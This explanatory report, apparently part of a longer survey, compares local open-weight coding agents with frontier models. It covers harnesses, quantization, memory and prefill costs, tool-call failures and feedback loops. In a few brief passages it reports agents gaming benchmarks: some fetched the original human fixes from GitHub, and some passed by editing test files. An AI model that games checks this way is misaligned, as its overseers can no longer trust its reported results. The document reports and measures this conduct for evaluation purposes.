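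Zhao and colleagues compared their local agents with two cloud models run in OpenHands, using results for the same 100 tasks from the public SWE-bench archive. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 68 tasks at about 2.8 million tokens each, and GPT-5 solved 70 at about 1.0 million. The best local pairing, Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands, solved 63 and used about 16 times as many tokens per solved task as GPT-5.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the cloud models' token use from published logs, at four characters per token, counting only visible text and tool calls. The estimates leave out any hidden reasoning, so the true totals are higher. By these estimates, 13 of the 18 local pairings used more tokens per solved task than either cloud model. The other five, all three Agentless pairings and two with AutoCodeRover, each solved at most 39 tasks. Local users do not pay by the token, but prompt processing (prefill)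 can be slow on consumer hardware.

A gap of 5 to 7 tasks might suggest that local models have nearly caught up. But Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 are both 2025 models, and the frontier has moved a long way since. Liu and Han provide a more current comparison. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified in the same three harnesses. They also blocked internet access, so that agents could not look up the original fixes. Of the 45 tasks rated at over an hour, Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38, Qwen3.8-27B solved 14 to 20 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15, depending on the harness and the run. On the shorter tasks the differences were smaller:

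| Shorter tasks solved, first run | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |

In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-27B was 17 points behind Opus 5.5 on the short tasks and about 36 points behind on the long ones. Liu and Han ran both Qwen models at 16 bits per parameter, so a quantized copy on a laptop might do somewhat worse. Any of these scores may also be higher because the model's training data included the fixes.

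### How much of the difference comes from the harness?

A 44-point difference between harnesses looks surprising given the other results in the same table. Among three harnesses that many developers use, the largest difference for any one model was about 9 points, and for Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it was 2 points or less. Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness to measure how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 long tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, as did swapping the harness, while swapping the model changed 26 percent.

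Rerunning also undercuts the idea that each harness is better at its own set of tasks. Liu and Han ran two harnesses twice with a Qwen model and found 12 tasks on which only one harness succeeded in each run. The same harness succeeded both times on 5 of those tasks, and the successful harness changed on the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

Several features of the Zhao study help to explain why its differences are so much larger:

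- Its 44-point range runs from OpenHands to AutoCodeRover, which worked without its regression tests. If the comparison covers only OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the two harnesses that both studies used, the difference is 4 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 2 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 22 for Devstral-Small.
- The limits on steps and time were not the same across harnesses, and Zhao and colleagues adjusted some of them during the experiment to stop runs from dragging on. Liu and Han gave every harness 300 steps, and very few runs reached that limit.
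- Each pairing attempted each task only once. If outcomes vary between reruns as much as they did for Liu and Han, two pairings have to differ by roughly seven tasks in 100 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. OpenHands and OpenCode are therefore tied with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The weakest SWE-agent result, Zhao and colleagues' score for Qwen3-Coder-Next, is particularly doubtful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 70.6 percent in SWE-agent on the full SWE-bench Verified, 71.1 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3 percent in OpenHands, with up to 300 turns per task. Developers' own figures are usually flattering, and Zhao and colleagues got lower scores in all three harnesses. But their score was 49 points lower in SWE-agent, compared with 14 in mini-SWE-agent and 8 in OpenHands, even though the model's training data included SWE-agent runs. Something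 in the setup, such as a limit or the connection between the model and the harness, probably stopped many runs that could have succeeded. For Devstral-Small in OpenHands, Zhao and colleagues' score of 54 percent was close to the 53.6 percent Mistral reported.

Internet access may also distort results. Before Liu and Han blocked it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original human fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 runs, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. Liu and Han discarded those results. Zhao and colleagues do not mention a block when describing their setup, so some of their agents' successful fixes may have been copied.

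Other comparisons agree with Liu and Han that the choice among current harnesses usually has little effect on the score but a considerable effect on cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. These three models are closer in strength than a local model and a frontier model are, which lowers the model's share. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Vats and Golev found score differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, and a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task.

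Harness effects may still be larger for local models than for strong ones. On Liu and Han's shorter tasks, the range across harnesses was about 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 5 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, against 2 for Opus 5.5. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the Qwen3.8-27B result seems to come mostly from replies that OpenCode did not continue. When Liu and Han reran 73 of the affected tasks twice with a higher cap, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this increase could be due to chance.

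Reports of a local model's score should name the harness and preferably include a second run. Switching between two well-configured current harnesses usually changes the score little, but a poorly matched harness can lower a local model's score by 20 points or more. The 17.4 percent that Alibaba reported for Gemma 4 26B A4B on SWE-bench Verified could reflect a poor match, since a single test in one harness cannot show whether the model is weak or poorly matched to the harness.

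### Harnesses built for small models

If local models lose more in a harness that does not suit them, a harness designed around their weaknesses might recover some of the gap. Lewis tested this with two additions that target long and repetitive runs. Once the context window is half full, the harness shortens the output of older commands, keeping the beginning and end of each and leaving the four newest outputs untouched. A simple detector also checks for repeated failing commands and repeated reading without an edit, and when it finds either, the harness sends the model a message to try something else. Neither addition requires another model call.

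Lewis ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with and without the package. Each attempt had 480 seconds.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved without the package | Solved with the package |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The package helped a lot when the context window was small but made no difference when there was plenty of space. In the smallest window, it recovered only about half of the performance the model lost compared with the largest window. It also raised the number of tasks that three other local models solved in the smallest window, from 22 to 53 for a version of Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8, and from 16 to 25 for Nvidia's Nemotron.

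The comparison somewhat overstates the package's benefit because, without it, a run stopped as soon as the context window was full, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode automatically condense the conversation and continue. Lewis also tested the additions together, so the results do not show how much the loop detector contributed. Lewis ran each test only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the result in the smallest window, where 34 tasks were solved only with the package and 5 only without it.

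The best-known harness for small models is little-coder. Its developer, Itay Inbar, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent* (2026), argues that ordinary harnesses assume abilities that small models lack, such as keeping to a plan, recovering from a bad edit and knowing when to stop deliberating. The harness takes over some of that work:

- The tool for writing files refuses to overwrite an existing one and directs the model to make a targeted edit. Otherwise a model that rewrites a whole file can destroy code that already worked.
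- After 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the harness stops the model, puts the partial reasoning back into the conversation and asks again with reasoning turned off.
- The harness prompts the model to read the project's instructions before it edits anything. It also adds short notes on tools and algorithms when they seem relevant, up to about 500 tokens per turn.
- Other code repairs malformed tool calls, catches empty replies and calls to tools that do not exist, and interrupts repetitive loops.

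Inbar tested the little-coder harness on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. A model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results after a failed first attempt (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*). Inbar ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9.7-billion-parameter model, quantized to about 4 bits on a laptop. The model solved 43 exercises (19.1 percent) in Aider, the harness the benchmark is named after, and an average of 45.6 percent over two runs in little-coder.

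Variation between runs does not explain an increase this large. The two little-coder runs had different outcomes on about 21 percent of exercises, while switching from Aider to little-coder changed the outcome on 36 percent. Little-coder alone solved 69 exercises, Aider alone solved 11, both solved 32 and neither solved 113. To try to make the comparison fair, Inbar gave Aider the same 32,768-token context window and a longer time limit than its default. An audit of little-coder's runs found edits to a test file in six exercises. Only two of those passed, and Inbar confirmed by hand that the test logic was intact.

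It is much less clear that the special mechanisms caused the increase. Aider gives the model two attempts per exercise, with one call each, and runs the tests after each attempt. Little-coder is an agent that can read files and revise its code for up to 20 turns. Inbar did not test an ordinary agent such as OpenCode, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The runs also used different randomness settings for the model's replies.

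Inbar's logs show that the mechanisms triggered often, which is weaker evidence that they helped than switching each off in turn would be. The refusal to overwrite files triggered on about 57 percent of exercises, but exercises of this kind normally start from a short stub, so many of the blocked rewrites would probably have destroyed little. The reasoning limit triggered about 0.9 times per exercise. The effect of the second attempt, which shows the model its failed tests, can be measured more directly. Without it the score would have been 37.6 percent, still about twice Aider's result with both attempts.

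Inbar also points out that little-coder with the 9.7-billion-parameter model beat the published scores of much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview. Those models ran in Aider, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness, and their scores in little-coder are unknown. LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* lists 88 percent for GPT-5, nearly twice the small model's score. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *little-coder* (2026), reports 78.7 percent for a later version of the harness with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is within 10 points of GPT-5. Much of the improvement over the 9.7-billion-parameter model presumably comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's larger size.

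Little-coder has done less well on longer work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved 24.6 percent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 9.2 percent with Qwen3.5-9B. Vaughan (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, gives the larger model a score of 51.5 on the same benchmark. The setups were very different, since Inbar used a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory and a limit of 40 turns, so the difference does not show that little-coder made the model worse. Still, a harness tuned for small models did not overcome those limits. Little-coder has no result for repairing real projects, because a run on SWE-bench Verified was still postponed in June, according to GitPedia's *Little coder* (2026).

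## What limits does one's own hardware set?

Little-coder's low score on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect the laptop it ran on. A computer's memory limits how much text a local model can work with, and its speed determines how long the user waits at each step. Both limits also depend on the inference server, the program that loads the model and answers the harness's requests. Common servers are llama.cpp, MLX for Apple computers, and vLLM and SGLang, which mostly run on data-centre GPUs.

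### What fills the memory

The weights usually take up the most memory. Quantized files are larger than their labels suggest because they also store scaling factors and may keep some parameters at higher precision. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.88 bits per parameter for a "4-bit" file of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8.5 for an "8-bit" one. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, so these files take about 18.6 GB and 32.4 GB, compared with 61 GB at 16 bits.

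The KV cache comes next. For every token the model processes, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at that token. The server stores them to avoid computing them again. The cache grows in proportion to the context, as Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026), in *UltraQuant*, point out. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, and each one stores 1,024 numbers per token at two bytes apiece:

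cache in bytes = tokens × 48 × 1,024 × 2

That is about 98 KB per token.

| Context (tokens) | Cache | Cache and 4-bit weights | Cache and 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.6 GB | 20.2 GB | 34.0 GB |
| 32,768 | 3.2 GB | 21.8 GB | 35.6 GB |
| 65,536 | 6.4 GB | 25.0 GB | 38.8 GB |
| 262,144 | 25.8 GB | 44.4 GB | 58.2 GB |

At the model's full window of 262,144 tokens, the cache needs more memory than the 4-bit weights. Abkin and colleagues ran both files on a 40 GB graphics card and chose 65,536 tokens as the largest context that fit, which agrees with the table. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, replace part of the cache with a fixed-size state, so their memory use grows more slowly.

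The memory a local model leaves free has to hold the user's other programs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes an independent researcher's attempts to get open-weight models to finish coding work between July and October 2026. Jain wanted the model to run alongside a browser, an editor and the usual development tools. On a laptop with 32 GB of memory, one 4-bit model of about 30 billion parameters ran with substantial swapping, as the computer kept moving data between memory and the much slower disk. Jain repeatedly had to choose between a stronger model and a smaller one that left room for a longer context.

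Lewis's tests showed that models solve fewer tasks when the context is short. Compaction, in which the harness condenses a conversation that has outgrown the window, can also go wrong. Jain deliberately lowered the compaction threshold in 12 tests with OpenCode and a larger Qwen model. Compaction happened in six of them, always in a helper agent that OpenCode had started, and none of those helpers finished its task.

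Storing the cache itself in fewer bits would make room for more context. Chakrabarti and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker AMD, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original SWE-bench. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 tasks with a 16-bit cache and 59 with their 4-bit one, and Qwen3-235B solved 28 and 24. Differences this small could be due to chance. Both models are far too large for a laptop, so the result may not carry over to local models.

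### What quantization does to an agent

Using the 4-bit file of Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of the 8-bit one frees 13.8 GB of memory, enough for about 140,000 more tokens of context. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the lower precision hurts the model's performance as an agent. A few controlled studies from 2026 address this question, but the evidence is thin, and none of them compares precisions on real bug reports like those in SWE-bench Verified.

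*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 115 competition problems, allowing each model up to five calls per problem to a tool that runs Python. It compared the 16-bit originals with 4-bit versions made by two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Problems solved | 16-bit | 4-bit (AWQ) | 4-bit (GPTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.8% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
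| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 13.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Devstral-Small | 4.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |

No single difference is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but the models solved so few problems that only a large loss would have reached significance. Scores fell in all six Qwen comparisons, and the 32B model lost about a fifth of its solved problems, so a modest loss is quite plausible.

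The models also worked differently after quantization. Over the three runs, the 16-bit 7B model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. Its AWQ version solved 25, all after running code. Devstral, by contrast, tried to run code less often, on 21 percent of problems under GPTQ, down from 42 percent, and most of its attempts did not follow the required format.

Abkin and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models on tasks that included nine bugs they had planted in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. With a context of 16,384 tokens and 24 turns, both versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B made 28 successful repairs in about 90 attempts, and roughly two thirds of the attempts ended at the context or turn limit. With 65,536 tokens and 250 turns, the 4-bit version made 45 repairs and the 8-bit version made 26. Nearly half of that difference comes from a single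 bug, on which the 8-bit version kept working until it hit a limit. Devstral Small 2 made 75 repairs in 90 attempts at either precision. On these tasks, then, the 4-bit versions made at least as many repairs as the 8-bit versions.

Quantization hurt tool calls more. On database questions, the 4-bit Qwen model omitted a tool call or wrote a malformed one in 27 of 60 attempts, compared with 3 of 60 at 8 bits. Often it had the right answer but left out the last closing brace. The harness rejected these calls, and each rejection used up a turn. On one question, the extra tokens from failed calls and other causes made the 4-bit version use 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. A more forgiving parser, or a server that only lets the model write valid calls, could probably avoid much of this.

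Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a similar pattern outside coding, in simulated customer service. The dense Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7 percent at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4 bits on telephone-support tasks, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark tolerates up to ten failed calls per conversation, so the score barely reflected this increase. When Jang and colleagues allowed only two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores widened to 16.7 points. Quantization mostly amplified errors that a model already made. Qwen3.6 models almost never made this mistake at 16 bits and rarely did at 4. At 8 bits, no model got measurably worse.

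Smaller models may tolerate 4 bits too. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 81.3 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 80.0 percent at 4 bits, which let it fit in about 6.5 GB. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models on tool-use tasks with Polish prompts, and all three collapsed between 3 bits and 2. The best model's success rate fell from 72 percent to under 5 percent. The tasks were about weather data, not code, but a 2-bit coding agent seems unlikely to work well.

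### Why a long prompt means a long wait

The server fills the KV cache during prefill, before it generates any of the reply. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while its memory read speed limits generation. Generation on a good laptop can be quite fast. Qwen3.6 and similar models reach 40 tokens a second on a Mac, which Raschka, in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, describes as close to the speed of GPT-5.5 in a subscription.

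A laptop reads a prompt much more slowly than a data-centre GPU. The time spent reading the prompt, called prefill time, grows linearly with the prompt's length, according to *PCR* (2026). In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton reports that a MacBook Pro running Qwen3.8 27B reads roughly 90 tokens a second. A data-centre GPU reads more than 10,000. A prompt of 18,000 tokens takes more than three minutes to read on the laptop and under two seconds in the data centre.

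An agent makes this worse because it sends the whole conversation again at every step. If a session starts with *s* tokens, adds *g* tokens per step and makes *n* model calls, a server that starts from scratch each time reads

*n* × *s* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 tokens

whereas one that keeps its earlier work reads only

*s* + *g* × (*n* − 1) tokens.

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a median of 42 calls and about 350 new tokens per call for frontier models working on SWE-bench. If a run starts with 18,000 tokens, a server that rereads the whole context on every call reads about 1.06 million tokens, while one that reads only what is new reads about 32,000. At 90 tokens a second, the first takes over three hours and the second takes six minutes. Everyday use can be much heavier. In a collection of ordinary Claude Code and Codex sessions, the median call carried 136,000 tokens,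 several times what most laptops have room for.

### How a server reuses what it has read

The second kind of server relies on prefix caching. The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same beginning produce the same cache for that part. When a new prompt starts the same way as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored cache for the shared part and processes only the rest. vLLM does this in blocks of 16 tokens by default and discards the least recently used blocks when it runs out of space. The match must be exact, so if one token near the start changes, the server must process everything after it again.

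Jain's records of Jain's own sessions show how much this matters in practice. The sessions passed through a gateway, a small program that translated requests between the harness and the server. In the table, a "cold" request reused none of its prompt, and a "warm" one reused most of it or at least 8,000 tokens. The waits are median times to the first new token.

| Model and source | Cold requests | Wait | Warm requests | Wait |
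|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, debugging sessions | 85 | 69.4 s | 280 | 2.8 s |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, gateway log | 259 | 67.0 s | 1,128 | 3.0 s |
| Nemotron Cascade 2, gateway log | 90 | 86.6 s | 338 | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, gateway log | 29 | 135.6 s | 282 | 2.0 s |

In a 60-turn session, cold starts at 69.4 seconds each would mean about 69 minutes of waiting, and warm starts at 2.8 seconds each about 3 minutes. The first turn is normally cold, so the realistic minimum is closer to 4 minutes. Jain did not match the cold and warm requests, so the 25-to-1 ratio does not isolate the effect of caching. The ratio is still plausible, because the cold debugging requests had 30,000 to 36,000 tokens to process and the warm ones fewer than 2,000.

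Several ordinary events can turn a warm request into a cold one:

- **Changing text near the top of the prompt.** A Japanese developer's note, *Claude Codeにおけるllama.cppのQwen3.5 KVキャッシュ無効化問題のメモ* (2026), traces delays of two to three minutes per request partly to a header that Claude Code altered every time. llama.cpp reprocessed about 24,000 tokens on each call. Turning the header off in Claude Code's settings removes that cause, and llama.cpp has since added a workaround. Timestamps, reordered tools and tool calls written back with different spacing have the same effect.
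- **The model's design.** The same note blames the fixed-size state in Qwen3.5, which a server can't simply cut back to an earlier point. Jain had a similar problem restoring Gemma's cache, and one slow case took about 70 seconds.
- **Changing the model or compacting the conversation.** Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns users that switching models causes a slow, uncached turn even in the cloud.
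- **Side requests.** Harnesses ask the model for session titles and summaries in the background. If the server has room for only one conversation, such a request can push the main one out of the cache. Jain counted 65 side requests, 44 of which reused nothing themselves.

### Nine harnesses on one laptop

The harness determines how long the first prompt is and how often the cache breaks, so the same model can feel very different to use in two harnesses. nasutton tested nine harnesses on a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip and 24 GB of memory, all running a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B in llama.cpp. Each harness attempted eight easy Python exercises three times, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt.

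| Harness | First prompt (tokens) | Wait on first turn | Median wait on later turns | Cache reuse | Passed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,171 | 12 s | 3.6 s | 96% | 11 |
| pi | 2,008 | 22 s | 1.3 s | 99% | 19 |
| chad | 2,563 | 26 s | 0.8 s | 99% | 24 |
| Cline | 5,876 | 64 s | 9.9 s | 94% | 17 |
| Codex | 7,804 | 88 s | 9.6 s | 94% | 19 |
| dsh | 8,052 | 94 s | 2.2 s | 99% | 18 |
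| Goose | 9,617 | 110 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 22 |
| Crush | 16,263 | 200 s | 1.8 s | 100% | 18 |
| OpenCode | 18,046 | 226 s | 4.6 s | 99% | 15 |

nasutton wrote chad, which is built for this model on Apple computers, so its result is not neutral. The timings for the nine came from llama.cpp's own accounting, which makes them harder to bias.

The wait on the first turn tracks the length of the prompt almost exactly, and most of that prompt is the harness's instructions and tool descriptions. nasutton estimates that a reasonably good model on a reasonably good laptop leaves room for about 32,000 tokens. OpenCode uses 56 percent of that before the task begins, while pi uses 6 percent, and files and test output must fit in the remainder. On later turns, caching brought the median wait under ten seconds for every harness, but a tenth of those turns still took about 20 to 50 seconds or more. Codex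 and Cline reused 94 percent of each prompt, and their later waits were several times longer than those of harnesses that reused 99 percent.

Side requests also slowed some harnesses. OpenCode sent 33 over its 24 attempts and Crush sent 51. Almost all overlapped with the agent's own work, so the two kinds of request competed for one chip.

Harnesses that started faster didn't necessarily pass more attempts. Goose started slowly and passed 22, but mini-SWE-agent started fastest and passed 11, with 14 timeouts. On harder tasks total tokens would matter more, and the 40-fold range between harnesses that Vats and Golev found in tokens per solved task would mean hours on a laptop. The server also affects the wait, and replacing llama.cpp with MLX cut chad's first wait from 26 seconds to 5, by chad's own measurement.

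### Tool calls that get lost on the way

A fast model is of no use as a coding agent if its tool calls never reach the harness. The model writes each call as text, in whatever format its developers trained it on. The server's parser has to convert that text into a structured request, and any gateway in between has to pass the request on unchanged. After running into mismatches at each of these points, Jain distinguished four levels of success: the model loads and responds, it writes coherent text, the harness receives and executes its tool calls, and the resulting code passes hidden checks. Whether the model can program is hard to judge from a setup that never reaches the third level.

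Some of the faults Jain found were in the serving software. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, one server setting clashed with the model's tool format, and too low an output limit could cut off tool calls. In another case, the gateway received a tool call in pieces and replaced each piece with the next instead of joining them. In another, the working directory never reached the model, so it had to guess file paths. A Qwen model went from passing 2 of 12 tests to passing all 12 as Jain changed the setup, although other things also changed between runs.

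Other faults came from the models. Some described a shell command in prose without calling the tool, and Gemma 4 wrote eight tool calls so malformed that the parser could extract nothing from them. Of 492 saved Gemma requests that offered tools, 294 ended in a tool call and 144 ended without one, though a reply without a tool call is sometimes correct. Across 2,816 gateway turns with timing data, 154 (5.5 percent) had one of four types of error, such as an empty reply or a broken stream. At that rate, a 60-turn session would have about three errors. Jain's gateway was under development at the time, so a finished product should do better.

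### What a local worker finished

Once the setup worked, Jain tested the fourth level by having Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, describe a piece of work for a local model to code. Claude then inspected the result and applied it. For comparison, Claude also did the tasks alone. Jain used hidden checks to determine whether the code worked.

The first study covered five small TypeScript tasks with three attempts at each. Claude alone passed all 15 attempts. With a 3-bit Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B as the worker, one way of delegating passed 12 of 15, and another, which let Claude split the work into parts, passed 14. All 26 successful delegated attempts kept the local model's code. Jain's gateway cut off the end of two prompts to the worker, both in failed attempts.

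The second study was stricter. It ran 15 new tasks three times each and gave the worker one try per run, with limits of 120 seconds and 4,096 output tokens. The worker also had to return its code in a fixed format and leave the parameter lists of existing functions unchanged. Claude working alone passed all 45 runs. With Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, 12 runs passed, and with a 4-bit Qwen3-Coder, none did.

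| What happened to the delegated attempt | Nemotron Cascade 2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's code applied and passed | 11 | 0 |
| Passed after Claude rewrote the code | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected for a changed parameter list | 13 | 26 |
| Rejected for an invalid format | 4 | 13 |
| Claude rejected the code after inspection | 8 | 5 |
| Time limit, cancellation or spending limit | 8 | 1 |

The laptop's speed was a minor cause, since only six attempts, all with Nemotron, ran past the 120 seconds. The parameter rule was the largest cause. The unfinished functions marked unused parameters with a leading underscore, as in `_entries`, and the workers often removed it when they started using the parameter, which is harmless in most code but broke the rule. Jain later ran the hidden checks on the 36 pieces of code that had failed only for this reason, without changing the code. Nineteen passed,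 12 from Qwen3-Coder and 7 from Nemotron. Even if Claude had accepted all of them, the totals would have been 12 and 19 out of 45, still far below Claude alone.

Delegating did not save money either. Jain priced Claude's tokens at list rates and divided the total by the number of successes. In the first study, each success cost $0.14 with Claude alone and $0.20 to $0.21 with delegation. In the second, it cost $0.15 with Claude alone and $1.31 with delegation to Nemotron, because Claude still had to read the project, write the instructions and check the result.

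All of this is one person's work, and the records are private, so nobody else can check them. The second study's workers all ran on one laptop. Jain is also developing self-hosted AI infrastructure with commercial potential, and an AI assistant helped write the tasks and the hidden checks. In the second study, a subscription limit stopped 16 sessions before they began, and Jain replaced them although the written plan said to keep them. Counting them as failures gives 37 of 45 for Claude alone and 8 of 45 for Nemotron, so the gap stays about as wide.

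The workers in the second study also had no chance to correct their errors. A message saying that a parameter name had changed would have been easy to act on. Jain proposes returning such errors to the worker and allowing one repair, but has not yet tested this.

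## How does a feedback loop work, and when could it narrow the gap?

A feedback loop returns errors, such as the changed parameter names in Jain's second study, to the model and lets it try again. A frontier model gets the same extra tries, so whether the gap narrows depends on how likely each model is to succeed on a retry and how often the checks are right.

### The loop step by step

Many AI programming tools generate code, validate it and repair it until it passes, as Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe. A typical version works like this:

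1. The model proposes a change, and the harness applies it to the files.
2. The harness runs the checks from cheapest to dearest: the linter, the type checker or compiler, the tests closest to the change, and then the full test suite. It stops at the first check that fails.
3. If every check passes, the loop ends in success.
4. If the model has used up its revisions, or if the same code or the same error has come back, the loop ends in failure.
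5. Otherwise the harness trims the error report and adds it to the prompt. The model revises its change, and the loop returns to step 2.

The order in step 2 saves time, because a linter usually takes less than a second and a full test suite can take minutes. It also keeps the report short, because one undefined name can make dozens of tests fail, and a log of those failures would contain only one useful line.

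Trimming test output matters more on a laptop than in a data centre. At the 90 tokens a second that nasutton measured, a model takes 100 seconds to read a 9,000-token test log and about three seconds to read a 300-token extract. A good extract keeps the name of the failing test, the expected and actual values, and the lines that point to the project's own code.

Developers often set the retry limit at three or five without testing whether that is enough. Kiecker and colleagues tested three inexpensive models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, and allowed up to ten repairs in six setups for writing code, writing tests and translating code. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing.

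The harness should also keep every version of the code, because a revision can break something that worked. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) points out that the share of runs that were correct at some point can rise while the share that are correct at the end falls. If the loop ends in failure, the harness can at least return the version that passed the most checks.

### Who starts the checks

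The harness can run a check automatically after every edit, or offer the check as a tool and let the model decide when to use it. Fu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the checks built into a harness and the tests and temporary scripts that an agent writes for itself.

An automatic check always runs, but it can interrupt unfinished work. For example, a model may add an import in one edit and the code that uses it in the next. A linter that runs between the two edits reports the import as unused, and the model may delete it.

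A model that chooses its own checks can pick the one relevant test or write a script that reproduces the bug. It can also skip checking or check too early. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of agents with open-weight models. In the largest group, 87.5 percent of runs had used a test command by 20,000 tokens, but only 32.8 percent had edited any code. Many of those early tests can only have shown how the project behaved before the fix.

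A sensible compromise is to run the linter after each edit and the tests when the model reports it has finished. If the tests fail, the harness sends the model back to work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) add in *Bounded Loops* that the model must not be able to change the check. Otherwise it could pass by editing a test, as some of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did.

Tests can also help a model before it writes anything. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, distinguish tests in the first prompt from tests whose failures the harness returns later. Kiecker and colleagues compared the two in one tool. The first repair raised the number of solved tasks almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but by under 5 percent when the prompt included them. Much of what looks like successful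 debugging can therefore be the model finding out what the task was.

### Three faults in one function

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes this file, `stats.py`:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values."""
    ordered = sorted(value)
    middle = len(ordered) / 2
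    return ordered[middle]
```

Line 3 uses `value`, but the parameter is called `values`. Line 4 divides with `/`, which always gives a decimal number in Python, but list positions must be whole numbers. Line 5 returns a single item even when the list has two middle values. The project has two tests, one with three numbers and one with four.

The harness first runs Ruff, a Python linter, and the model receives:

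```
stats.py:3:22: F821 Undefined name `value`
```

The message gives the file, the line, the column, a rule code and the fault. The model changes `value` to `values`. Ruff now passes, so the harness runs the type checker mypy:

```
stats.py:5: error: No overload variant of "__getitem__" of "list" matches argument type "float"  [call-overload]
```

(The harness has cut three further lines listing the kinds of position a list accepts.) This message is harder to use, because it points to line 5, where the code uses the number, and the fault is in line 4. The model has to trace `middle` back and replace `/` with `//`, which rounds down to a whole number. Both tools now pass, so the harness runs the tests with pytest:

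```
>       assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
```

Here the model gets an input, the wrong result and the right one, but no line number in `stats.py`. It has to work out that a list of four has two middle values. It replaces the last line with:

```python
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
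    return ordered[middle]
```

Every check passes, and the loop ends after three feedback rounds. A limit of two rounds would have stopped it one revision too early. Since mypy also reports undefined names, a harness that ran both tools before replying to the model would probably have returned the first two errors together and saved a model call.

The messages became less specific with each round, and this seems to matter to real models too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) returned error messages to seven models that had failed short Python exercises. On the HumanEval benchmark, the models eventually repaired about 77 percent of undefined-name errors, 66 percent of syntax errors and 45 percent of wrong results.

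### Success over several tries

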